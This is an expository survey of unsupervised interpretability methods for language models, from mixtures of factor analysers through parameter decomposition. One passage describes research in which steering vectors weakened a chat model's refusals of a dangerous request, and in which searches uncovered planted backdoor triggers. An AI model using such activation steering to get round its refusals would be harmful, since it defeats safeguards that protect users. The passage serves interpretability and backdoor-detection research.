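A mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s, combines clusters and directions by giving each region a centre and a few directions of its own. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) applied MFA to language models in *From Directions to Regions*. Their group includes all three researchers who wrote the earlier study of semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation.

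The model is a recipe for generating activation vectors. First, pick region $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, its mixture weight. Start at the region's centre $\mu_k$. Then draw $R$ random numbers $z$ from a standard normal distribution and use them to move along the region's local directions, which are the columns of a matrix $W_k$. Finally, add a little independent noise $\varepsilon$ to each entry:

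$$a = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

Each region is then a cloud of points stretched along at most $R$ directions. Its covariance is $C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$, where the diagonal matrix $\Psi$ contains the noise variances, which all regions share. The probability density of a vector under the whole model is

$$p(a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(a \mid \mu_k, C_k)$$

To fit the model, Shafran and colleagues used K-means to find starting centres, gave every region the same initial weight and set the local directions at random. They then adjusted the weights, centres, local directions and noise together, using gradient descent to minimise the average of $-\log p(a)$ over the data.

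The fitted model describes a new vector in two steps. The first is to work out which region it belongs to. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it came from region $k$ is

$$r_k(a) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(a \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_i \pi_i\, \mathcal{N}(a \mid \mu_i, C_i)}$$

The second step is to estimate where in the region it lies:

$$\hat z_k = \left(I + W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} W_k\right)^{-1} W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} (a - \mu_k)$$

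The reconstruction is $\sum_k r_k(\mu_k + W_k \hat z_k)$. If one region has nearly all the probability, this is approximately that region's centre plus a local offset. Suppose a region in two dimensions has centre $(10, 0)$, one local direction $(0, 2)$ and noise variance 1 in each entry. For the vector $(10.5, 3)$, the estimate is $\hat z = 2 \times 3/(1+4) = 1.2$, so the offset is $(0, 2.4)$ and the reconstruction is $(10, 2.4)$, with the remaining $(0.5, 0.6)$ counted as noise.

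The local directions have the same ambiguity as the factors in an ordinary matrix factorisation. Rotating the columns of $W_k$ among themselves leaves $W_k W_k^\top$ unchanged, so the data determines only the subspace they span. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the local subspace as the unit of analysis.

#### The regions in two language models

The researchers trained 12 of these models on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using two layers of each. They set $K$ to about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten local directions per region, and trained each model on 100 million activation vectors. The largest has about 32,000 centres and 320,000 local directions, far more than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's residual stream.

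Some regions covered a single token, such as "National", while others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. Moving an activation toward the "National" centre promoted words like "Institute" and "Museum". Moving along individual local directions promoted narrower groups, such as sports leagues or congressional committees. Even with 32,000 regions, most of Llama's were broad, whereas Gemma's were more often tied to particular tokens.

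Shafran and colleagues argue that a complicated concept often covers several neighbouring regions. For example, separate regions for happiness and surprise are both part of a larger area for emotions. They asked a language model whether each of 670 regions shared a theme with its three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour did for 61 percent of the regions, and all three did for 20 percent. This is fairly weak support, since 39 percent had no related neighbour among the three.

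They also compared reconstructions with those of the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. They write that SAEs had lower error in every setting, but in their reported figures, MFA with 32,000 regions had lower error in two of the four layers (4.48 against 4.60 in Gemma's layer 18, and 0.004 against 0.023 in Llama's layer 8), and SAEs had lower error in the other two. K-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of an MFA with the same number of regions, so the local directions capture a good deal of structure.

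The methods differed most in interpretability. For 50 activation vectors per method, the researchers calculated what share of the reconstruction came from interpretable parts, weighting each part by its length. The average was 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for SAEs. But the researchers tested the two methods differently. Annotators counted an MFA offset as interpretable if the vector's neighbours in the region shared something that distant vectors lacked, while a language model checked whether each active SAE latent's published description fitted the context. An MFA description also has only two parts, so it gets a perfect score if both are judged interpretable.

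#### Localisation and steering

Shafran and colleagues then used four tasks from a public benchmark to test whether MFA could locate variables that a model uses. In three, the variable is the continent, country or language that the model associates with a place. In the fourth, it is a pointer to the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. A method scores well if changing what it identifies as the variable changes the model's answer as it should.

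For MFA, the researchers used desiderata-based masking (DBM), a supervised procedure that learns which of a method's units to include. The benchmark tests SAEs the same way and also includes DBM applied directly as a baseline. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses supervision to find a subspace for the variable and is the strongest method on the benchmark.

| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
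|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
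| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA scored higher than SAEs on all eight tasks and higher than DBM on five. It scored lower than DAS on six, including Llama's multiple-choice task, where it was more than 20 points behind DAS and also scored lower than PCA. MFA had an advantage over the SAEs because the researchers fitted new, much smaller mixtures of 25 to 250 regions to the benchmark's own training prompts, while the SAEs had to cover text in general.

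It is also unclear how much the regions contributed. On the three tasks about places, a single factor analyser, with no division into regions, did as well as the mixture. In Gemma, the centres alone also did as well. Those results don't show that a model needs both regions and local directions. On the multiple-choice task, the single factor analyser fell to about 35 percent in both models, and the centres alone fell to 39 percent in Gemma. Shafran and colleagues take this as evidence that local structure matters in harder tasks. But PCA is also a global method, and it scored 77.9 and 74.3. The single factor analyser may have failed because it had only as many directions as one region of the mixture.

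For steering, they moved the activation part of the way towards a region's centre:

$$a' = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\mu_k$$

The researchers compared steering with 250 random MFA centres and 250 random SAE latents in each layer, scoring the generated text for fluency and the intended concept. MFA's median score was roughly double that of the SAEs in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at Llama's layer 8. MFA also beat the supervised difference-in-means method in most settings. Two methods did better than MFA: ReFT-r1, which learns a steering direction from labelled examples, and telling the model what to write about.

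The gain came from expressing the concept more strongly. Fluency was usually somewhat lower than with SAEs, perhaps because moving toward a centre overwrites part of the original activation. In a test on Gemma, adding the centre to the activation instead of moving the activation toward it lowered the average score from 0.24 to 0.12 out of 2. This fits the idea that a centre is a location, not a direction. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results.

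MFA assumes that activation vectors form clouds that each vary in only a few directions, rather than assuming superposition. It can still represent overlapping features, because directions in different clouds can overlap freely and their total number can far exceed the number of dimensions. But each cloud has only ten directions, so if 20 features vary independently within one, the model can't capture them all.

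MFA also partly shares K-means' problem with combinations. If the difference between singular and plural matters in thousands of regions, MFA has to learn a separate direction for it in each one, and it does not link these directions. It may also assign vectors unlike the training data to the nearest region even if none fits.

### Features with more than one dimension

A smaller change to the usual picture is to keep the sum of features but give each feature several coordinates:

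$$a = \sum_j V_j c_j$$

Here $V_j$ is a matrix whose columns span feature $j$'s subspace, and $c_j$ is a list of coordinates instead of a single strength. If every $V_j$ has one column, this is the ordinary linear feature model.

A subspace with several dimensions is a useful unit only if it doesn't split into smaller ones. A plane containing two independent features splits into two directions, which researchers can treat separately without losing anything. The plane containing the weekday circle doesn't split this way, because a point's two coordinates on a circle depend on each other whichever axes are chosen. On a circle of radius 1, for example, if one coordinate is 0, the other must be 1 or −1. Researchers call such a feature irreducible. Engels and others, who found the weekday circle, call their account the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis, which still allows these features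 to overlap.

They searched for these features by training an SAE, grouping latents that point in similar directions, and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. Any mistakes in the SAE carry over to the results. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) looks for subspaces directly in the activations.

### Neighbour distance minimisation

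Huang and Hahn question the standard explanation of superposition, which is that sparse features can share dimensions because they rarely occur together. They suggest that the features that rarely occur together might not be a random selection. If the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token, and if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it isn't Bob. These features are mutually exclusive, so their directions can overlap with little interference. Features from different groups, such as the previous token and the subject, often occur together, so keeping the groups perpendicular would prevent interference between them. Each group would then have its own subspace and act like a variable that takes one value at a time.

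They checked this in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, using 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features were split into two groups of 20, with at most one feature active per group. After training, directions within a group overlapped, but the two groups were perpendicular. The separation weakened when each group was inactive 75 percent of the time, so the argument may not hold for variables that are rarely relevant.

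#### How the method works

Neighbour distance minimisation looks for such subspaces using only activation vectors. It learns a matrix $R$ that rotates (and possibly reflects) the space, then cuts the rotated vector $\hat a = Ra$ into consecutive blocks $\hat a^{(1)}, \dots, \hat a^{(S)}$. For each block of each vector, it finds the most similar block among many other vectors. Training adjusts $R$ to bring these neighbours closer together:

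$$\min_R\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left\lVert \hat a_n^{(s)} - \hat a_{n^*}^{(s)} \right\rVert \qquad \text{with } R^\top R = I$$

Here $n^*$ is the nearest neighbour of vector $n$ within block $s$, so a vector can have a different neighbour in each block.

To see why this should separate the variables, suppose that a layer represents two independent variables, each with 100 equally likely values. If a block contains only one of them, it has 100 possible points, so in a sample of 1,000 vectors almost every vector will exactly match another. If the block mixes the two, it may have 10,000 possible points, and about nine in ten vectors will have no exact match. Mixing the variables therefore tends to increase the distance to the nearest neighbour.

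There is also a more general argument from information theory. The total correlation of the blocks measures how much they depend on one another:

$$C = \sum_{s=1}^{S} H\!\left(\hat a^{(s)}\right) - H(\hat a)$$

where $H$ is entropy. Rotating the space doesn't change the entropy of the whole vector, so lowering the entropies of the blocks lowers $C$. Statisticians can estimate entropy from the distances between nearest neighbours, so bringing neighbours closer should make the blocks less dependent. Huang and Hahn call this interpretation heuristic. The entropy estimate uses the logarithm of the distance, which they left out of the training objective because it didn't help.

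The method also sets the block sizes during training. It starts with small blocks of equal size and regularly estimates the mutual information between each pair, which measures how much one block reveals about the other. If this exceeds a threshold that depends on their size, it merges the two blocks and continues training. It stops when no pair exceeds the threshold.

#### Results in toy and language models

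In the toy model with 40 features, the method recovered the two groups almost perfectly, in two blocks of six dimensions each. It came close to the right answer with 160 features in 32 dimensions and 400 features in 64, but the rotation sometimes got stuck before it had fully separated the groups.

The researchers divided the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream into 11 to 13 subspaces, depending on the layer. They tested the subspaces with patching, which replaces one subspace's part of an activation with its value from a different prompt. If a subspace contains a variable, patching that subspace should have a large effect, and patching the others should have little.

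The experiments used two tasks that other researchers had already traced through the network. In one, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the other, it completes a sentence saying that a war lasted from 1732 to 17__, and has to choose an ending above 32. Patching one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the total probability of valid years by 30 percentage points. The next largest effect was 5 points.

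Across five tests, they measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace has the entire effect. Averaged over the raw effect, the effect per dimension and the effect per unit of variance, the score was 0.71 for neighbour distance minimisation, 0.56 for subspaces from grouped SAE latents, 0.38 for the better of two PCA versions and 0.21 for random subspaces. The grouped latents did better on some individual measures, especially for locating the repeated name in the first task, where they scored 0.74 on the raw effect and neighbour distance minimisation scored 0.50.

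The average is somewhat optimistic because Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of settings, which scored between 0.52 and 0.71, and reported the one that did best on these same tests. They chose the SAE baseline's settings in a similar way. With similar settings, using text from OpenWebText instead of MiniPile reduced the score from 0.71 to about 0.6.

To interpret the subspaces, the researchers took the part of an activation in one subspace and looked for other inputs whose activations were similar in that subspace. In one layer with 11 subspaces, different subspaces tracked the previous token, the position in the text, the topic and whether an unusual token had appeared before. Five tracked slightly different versions of the local context, and two had no clear interpretation. Each subspace usually tracked the same kind of information across inputs, so a researcher could understand it from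 a few examples without interpreting every value separately.

They also tested two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, on prompts that contradicted what the models knew. One prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asks which field he won it in. In Qwen, patching a 256-dimensional subspace with values from a prompt about an invented person made the model choose the answer in the prompt every time, up from about 60 percent. Disrupting the information from the prompt in that subspace did not have this effect. A different, 64-dimensional subspace was important for using that information. Nobody has traced the full mechanism in these models, so the result shows that the two subspaces play different roles, but not exactly what they contain.

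Patching can also mislead, because changing part of an activation may produce a vector that would never otherwise occur and trigger a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Huang and Hahn argue that this is less likely with their subspaces because they are relatively independent, so many combinations of their values should already occur in the network.

#### Overlap within subspaces, but not between them

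Instead of superposition, neighbour distance minimisation assumes that a layer has a limited number of fairly independent variables in perpendicular subspaces. Any number of features can overlap within a subspace. In the first toy model, each six-dimensional block contained 20 features. Dividing the layer into subspaces avoids the worst of K-means' problem with combinations. For example, ten subspaces with 100 clusters each need only 1,000 centres to describe $100^{10}$ combinations.

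The subspaces themselves cannot overlap. If a network stores more variables than can fit in perpendicular subspaces, no rotation will separate them. This happened in a toy model with four groups of features in ten dimensions, where two of the groups shared space.

The authors also acknowledge that their partition is too coarse. In GPT-2 Small, they started with blocks of 32 dimensions, and merging only makes blocks larger, so the method could not return more than 24 subspaces. A variable with only a few values, such as sentiment, probably needs far fewer than 32 dimensions and would have to share a block with something else. Smaller blocks might separate such variables, but the authors had too little computing power to test many block sizes.

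## Finding directions by their effect on the rest of the network

Neighbour distance minimisation, like PCA and K-means, uses only activation vectors, so it can separate two variables even if no later layer uses either of them. Gradients show which directions affect the rest of the network, at least for small changes. The gradient of a later quantity with respect to an activation vector lists how quickly that quantity changes as each entry of the vector changes.

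In the earlier example of ten ReLU neurons that approximate $x^2$, the next layer reads their activation vector $h$ only through the weighted sum $w \cdot h$. If $y$ is any quantity that the network computes later, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial h} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial (w\cdot h)}\; w$$

Every gradient is a multiple of $w$, so a researcher who collected gradients over many inputs would find this direction immediately.

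### The Local Interaction Basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues combined activations with gradients to find features. They assumed that features are directions that don't line up with the neurons, and that there are no more features than dimensions. They knew of the evidence for superposition, but wanted to test what they considered the simpler hypothesis. Bushnaq later turned to splitting weights into subcomponents.

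The method starts with ordinary principal components in the final layer and works backwards. In each earlier layer, it changes the basis twice. The first step is PCA followed by rescaling, so that every remaining direction has a variance of 1:

$$\tilde a = D^{-1/2}\, U (a - \bar a)$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average activation vector, the rows of $U$ are the principal components, and the diagonal matrix $D$ contains their variances. This step also drops directions with almost no variance.

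The second step uses the Jacobian $J(x)$, a table of gradients for input $x$. Its entry $J_{ij}(x)$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the next layer's basis changes with coordinate $j$ of $\tilde a$. The researchers average over $n$ inputs and find the eigenvectors of the result:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x J(x)^\top J(x) = V^\top \Lambda V, \qquad \hat a = \Lambda^{1/2}\, V \tilde a$$

The rows of $V$ are the new directions, and $\Lambda$ records how strongly each one affects the next layer. The method drops directions with almost no effect and scales the rest by their importance.

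The rescaling in the first step makes a direction's importance depend on both how much it varies and how strongly the next layer responds to it. Suppose one principal component has a standard deviation of 10 but no effect on the next layer, while another has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a gradient of 20. PCA ranks the first far above the second. In the rescaled coordinates, their gradients are $10 \times 0 = 0$ and $0.1 \times 20 = 2$, so the method drops the first and keeps the second. Because the method works backwards through the layers, the next layer's basis already excludes directions that don't affect later layers, so effects on those directions aren't counted.

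The Local Interaction Basis starts with the same rescaling as independent component analysis, but it uses the gradients to choose its rotation, in the hope that each direction will affect only a few directions in the next layer. For a single input, the singular vectors of the gradients give the sparsest possible interactions, but gradients differ across inputs and the method must use one basis for all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues have not proven that their choice is always the sparsest.

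To test it, they estimated the strength of every connection between directions in neighbouring layers. They then removed as many of the weakest connections as possible without letting performance fall below a set level. A basis that needs fewer connections to maintain that level has sparser interactions.

#### Modular addition and image classification

The first test used five small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Networks trained on this task typically represent the numbers with cosines of a few frequencies, so a good feature should usually involve just one frequency. Bushnaq and colleagues looked at the leading 25 directions between the attention and MLP layers of each network. Across the five networks, 14 PCA directions seemed to have no effect on later layers, compared with 3 in the new basis. PCA also returned many irrelevant directions just before the output, but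 applying it after the next linear step could avoid that problem.

The new directions were not consistently easier to interpret than PCA's. The researchers counted how many of the top ten directions in each layer had at least 90 percent of their variance explained by a single frequency. The totals were 74 for the new basis and 68 for PCA, but without one of the networks, PCA was slightly ahead, by 63 to 61. These counts don't support the paper's conclusion that the method is more interpretable than PCA on its toy models. The results on sparsity were also mixed. The new basis needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP layer in only three.

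The new basis did better on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of six kinds of animals and four kinds of vehicles. The researchers trained five networks with two hidden layers of 60 neurons each, which reached an accuracy of only about 47 percent. The new basis needed fewer connections than PCA in every layer of every network. In one network, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep the accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

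The method also found one direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several directions. Used as a classifier, the direction in the final layer had an area under the ROC curve of 0.932, close to the full network's 0.946. However, the animal or vehicle label explained only 54 percent of the variance along that direction. To check whether the rest had another purpose, the researchers replaced each activation along the direction with the average for the picture's true category. Accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent. This confirms that the network uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles. It is weaker evidence that the remaining variance was noise, because giving the network the right category could raise accuracy even if the replacement also removed useful information.

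#### Language models

The gains over PCA mostly disappeared in language models. In the middle of GPT-2 Small, a token's position in the text explained about 97 percent of the variance in the first four directions, and PCA found much the same directions. Most of the other directions the researchers examined had no clear meaning in either basis. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this did not explain why other text activated it moderately.

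In both bases, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95 percent of GPT-2 Small's connections before its loss rose by 0.1, which they regard as a fairly large increase. Interactions were usually slightly sparser in the new basis in the MLP layers and in some early attention layers. The improvement was more consistent in TinyStories-1M, a million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. But they thought that even a similar improvement in GPT-2 would not make its connections readable, and they found no separate modules in either model. They concluded that the method had not achieved its goal in these language models.

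They suspect it was wrong to assume that language models have no more features than dimensions. The failure is some evidence for this, but it has other possible explanations. The method requires its directions to be perpendicular after rescaling, and real features need not be. A rare feature also has a small variance, so it may still rank low, as it does in PCA. Either problem could make the method fail even if the assumption were true.

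### Grouping examples by the weights they use

Gradients with respect to the weights can remove the limit on the number of units. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's abilities consist of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, changing the weights in that part should affect both, so their gradients should be similar.

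They tested this on the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters, not counting its embeddings. They selected 10,000 tokens to which the model had assigned a probability of at least 90 percent. For each token, they computed the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the model's weights and rescaled it to length one. They then measured the angle between every pair of gradients and grouped the tokens with spectral clustering, a method that needs only the similarity between each pair.

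With 400 clusters, many made sense. One contained examples in which the model had to continue a numbered sequence, even though the correct tokens were different numbers. Most clusters, however, contained predictions of the same token. After inspecting these, the researchers thought the examples in each cluster usually shared a reason for the prediction as well as the token. But predicting the same token tends to make gradients in the final layers similar, even when the network arrives at the prediction in different ways.

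Clustering assigns each token to one skill, an assumption that Michaud and colleagues call probably unrealistic. When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to predicting each one. K-means has the same difficulty with combinations of features. The clusters also show which predictions belong together, but not how the network makes them. The method takes a lot of memory too, since 10,000 gradients with 19 million entries each come to 190 billion numbers.

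The researchers also predicted that cluster sizes would follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08, based on how loss falls as the models get larger. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The measurement is compatible with the theory but too imprecise to support it strongly.

### Local Loss Landscape Decomposition

In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) let several parts of the network contribute to each gradient. They look for a set of changes to the weights, called subnetworks, that can be combined a few at a time to rebuild the gradient for any input.

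They don't use the gradient of the training loss. Instead, they pair each input $x$ with a second input chosen at random, and ask how changing the weights would move the first output towards or away from the second. If $y_r$ is the network's output on the second input and $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, the gradient is

$$g = \nabla_W\, D\big(f(x, W),\, y_r\big)$$

The method then learns an input vector and an output vector for each subnetwork $c$, and rebuilds the gradient from the subnetworks with the largest strengths:

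$$g \approx \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top}} \left(v_c^{\text{in}}\cdot g\right) v_c^{\text{out}}$$

This method resembles a TopK sparse autoencoder trained on gradients. It can have more subnetworks than a layer has dimensions, but doesn't have to. The researchers also restrict each subnetwork to low-rank changes in each weight matrix, both to save computation and because a small part of a network should handle only a few features.

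The method recovered superposed features in a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model, with five features in two dimensions. Each of its five subnetworks stored and read out one feature, in almost exactly the original direction. The reconstruction error was 19 percent, which the researchers attribute to interference when several features are present. In a second toy model, ten inputs passed through five hidden units, and each output was a weighted sum of all the inputs. The computations for different inputs therefore shared weights. The subnetworks still separated the inputs, with an error of 6.4 percent, and the weights inferred from them matched the true ones closely ($r^2 = 0.92$).

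A third model had 30 inputs in six groups that were always active together. Given eight subnetworks, the method found one for each group and left two unused. Without spare subnetworks, training often got stuck. The hardest case was a network with four hidden layers that squared each of five inputs. Five subnetworks matched the five inputs, but the error was 32 percent. This was partly because the settings allowed an average of only half a subnetwork per example. Moving the weights along one subnetwork mainly affected the corresponding output, even when the move was fairly large.

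Chrisman and colleagues also split one attention block of an 8-million-parameter TinyStories model into 100 subnetworks. Many seemed to have recognisable roles, such as completing "Once upon" or predicting "head" after "Tom shook his", but the reconstruction error was 40 percent. The error was 23 percent for one block of the image model MobileNet, but many of its subnetworks were harder to interpret and 40 percent were never used. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary and did little tuning. They judged the subnetworks mainly by looking at the examples each one affected most, and did not compare them with subnetworks from a random network. Heap and colleagues' results for sparse autoencoders show why that comparison is needed.

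The method also gives an incomplete account of the weights. Its subnetworks rebuild gradients but need not add up to the original weights, and Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, contrast it with approaches that require this. A mechanism that contributes to every output may also be hard to find, because the method looks for parts that matter only some of the time. Finally, a gradient describes the effect of a very small change. If a ReLU neuron is off, its gradient is zero, even though a larger change could switch it on.

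### Searching for changes with a large effect

Unsupervised steering vectors test larger changes directly. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector $\theta$ to the residual stream at an early layer and search for the vector that changes a later layer the most. The length of $\theta$ is fixed at $R$, since otherwise the search could simply make it longer. If $Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the later layer's activation vector for token $t$ of prompt $i$, a simple version of the objective is

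$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = R}\ \sum_{i}\sum_t \left\lVert Z_{i,t}(\theta) - Z_{i,t}(0)\right\rVert^2$$

The search starts from a random vector and improves it by gradient ascent. To find different behaviours, the researchers repeat the search and require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. A single prompt can be enough, and nobody has to specify a behaviour in advance.

For a very small $R$, the change in the later layer is approximately $J\theta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian between the two layers, so the best direction is the leading singular vector of $J$. This is close to the calculation in the Local Interaction Basis. Mack tried the first few directions of this kind on one prompt and found that they did nothing interesting at any length. The full search finds directions whose effects appear only with longer vectors. The length still has to be right, because short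 vectors have little effect and long ones produce gibberish. Random vectors of a suitable length mostly led the model to rephrase its usual answer.

In one experiment, Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on a dangerous request that the chat model Qwen-14B normally refuses. Most only changed the wording of the refusal, but two made the model treat the request as part of a fantasy or computer game, and two others weakened its refusals. Subtracting either of the last two made the model refuse some harmless requests. The vector that evoked the game Minecraft had a similar effect on unrelated questions. When asked how to tame a cat, the model explained how to do it in Minecraft.

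A second experiment tested whether the search could find behaviours that the researchers had planted. They trained small Qwen models to solve arithmetic problems normally, except that certain numbers triggered a declaration of love for cheese and others triggered a repeated hostile phrase. They then trained 100 vectors on one problem that contained neither trigger. At least one vector produced each hidden behaviour, in both the base and chat models. The search failed to find a subtler change, in which the model swapped addition for multiplication on certain problems.

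These results suggest that a search for large effects might find, from one prompt, a behaviour that never occurs in the data used to fit a sparse autoencoder or PCA. Those methods are based on reconstruction, so they are unlikely to represent such a behaviour. But finding some important directions is much easier than listing them all. Each search ends at a local optimum that depends on the starting vector, the prompt, the two layers and the length, and nothing indicates when all the important directions have been found.

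The number of vectors is also a poor guide to the number of features. On a prompt that led a base model to answer arithmetic questions directly, 7 of 32 perpendicular vectors made the model work through the problem step by step, and one of the seven raised its accuracy from 11 to 63 percent. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024) reports a more extreme case, in which a search that started with one steering vector found more than 800 perpendicular ones with similar effects. Few people would conclude that the model has 800 separate features for writing code.

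The vectors could all work partly through one underlying direction. But the squared overlaps of perpendicular unit vectors with any single direction add up to at most 1, so for 800 vectors the typical overlap is at most $1/\sqrt{800}$, or about 0.035. A typical vector would have to be about 28 times as long as one along that direction to push the activations equally far along it. Either a small push is enough to make the model write code, or many directions lead to the same behaviour. In both cases, perpendicular vectors need not represent different features.

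Like patching, steering can push the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce, so the network may behave differently than it normally does. For example, the Minecraft vector made the model give wrong instructions for taming a wolf in the game, although the unsteered model answered correctly when asked about Minecraft. The search also doesn't involve reconstructing ordinary activation vectors, so it doesn't show which of the directions it finds are present, or how strongly, when the model processes normal text.

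## Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into a sum of simple pieces. The network's normal behavior depends on these weights, whereas a steering vector shows how the network behaves when someone changes its activations.

The approach relies on a network using only some of its weights on each input. If part of a weight matrix reads from a direction that is missing from the current activation vector, that part contributes nothing. If a ReLU neuron is off, its outgoing weights have no effect. A researcher should be able to remove these unused weights without changing the output for that input. Weights that the network needs together on many different inputs probably belong to the same mechanism.

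### Pieces that add up to the network

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the approach in January 2025 and set three conditions. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on each input, and each piece should be as simple as possible, which in practice means having a low rank and occupying few layers. Without the first condition, which Local Loss Landscape Decomposition doesn't impose, the pieces could describe a different network that gives the same outputs. The third is needed because a single piece containing the whole network would meet the first two.

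The toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with five features in two dimensions, shows what such pieces look like. If only feature $i$ is present, the network uses only column $W_i$ of its weight matrix. The natural pieces are therefore the five columns:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{5} W_i\, e_i^\top$$

Here $e_i$ is a list with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so each piece is a rank-one matrix that maps feature $i$ to the direction $W_i$. Singular value decomposition can't find all five pieces, because the full matrix has rank two. If the network had instead stored two features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, three of the columns would be close to zero and the same procedure would return two useful pieces. The method therefore doesn't presuppose superposition.

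The 2025 paper also uses these pieces to define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. This would exclude an arbitrary combination such as "cat or car", unless the network had weights dedicated to it. But the definition is only as good as the method for finding mechanisms, and the first method worked only on very small networks.

### The first two methods

In that first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), each piece is a full set of weights for the whole network, so one piece can span several layers. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each piece contributes to the output. It keeps the pieces with the largest estimates, runs the network on their sum alone, and adjusts them so that the output matches the original network's. A penalty on the singular values of the pieces in use keeps their rank low.

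APD found the five columns in the toy model and also worked on a model with 40 features in 10 dimensions. The directions were almost exactly right, but the pieces were about 6 to 11 percent too short. A harder test used a network with 100 inputs and only 50 neurons, trained to compute $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each input. The network spread each function over several neurons, which worked better than giving each neuron one function and leaving half of the functions out. APD returned a piece for each function. Removing half of the pieces barely changed the output if the pieces for the current input were kept, but caused large errors if they were among those removed. Some pieces also contained part of a second function, and this happened more often when the 50 neurons were split between two layers.

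APD was impractical for larger networks. If every piece is as big as the network, the memory needed could grow with the square of the network's size. The researcher also has to choose in advance how many pieces should be active, which nobody knows for a real model. Gradients can also give a poor estimate of the effect of removing a piece entirely.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced each of these parts. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents, which take far less memory than APD's components. SPD learns to predict which subcomponents the network can do without, and tests the predictions by removing random amounts of those subcomponents. This replaces APD's reliance on gradients and a fixed number of active pieces. SPD recovered the columns in both toy models with the right directions and lengths within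 about 1 percent of the true ones. It also handled a network that spread 102 functions over 51 neurons in three layers, whereas APD had struggled with more than two layers.

In another experiment, the researchers tested for feature splitting by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, into the middle of the toy model with two dimensions. A transcoder could keep dividing this step among more and more specialised latents. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the matrix but used only two, the smallest number that can add up to it. APD failed on this network.

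The number of mechanisms found in the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons depended on details of the method. APD had divided the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs into about 100 pieces, one for each function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that the network needed together, or a single mechanism of rank 50. The researchers hadn't known which answer to expect, but they now think that SPD was right and that they had chosen a poor number of active pieces for APD. SPD also split the matrix into roughly one piece per function when the pressure to use few subcomponents was too strong. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that most of this splitting disappeared after they fixed a flaw that had let subcomponents be used in slightly negative amounts.

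Christensen and Smith extended SPD to transformers. They used it on a small artificial model to find induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. They also used it to decompose part of GPT-2 Small. In April 2026, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) became the first method to decompose a complete language model.

### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

VPD uses the same kind of subcomponents as SPD, but adds a leftover matrix $\Delta$ so that the sum is exact:

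$$W = \Delta + \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

For each token, every subcomponent then gets a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. If it is 0, removing any amount of the subcomponent should leave the network's output unchanged, and if it is 1, the output depends on keeping all of the subcomponent. The leftover always has an importance of 0, so removing it should never change the output.

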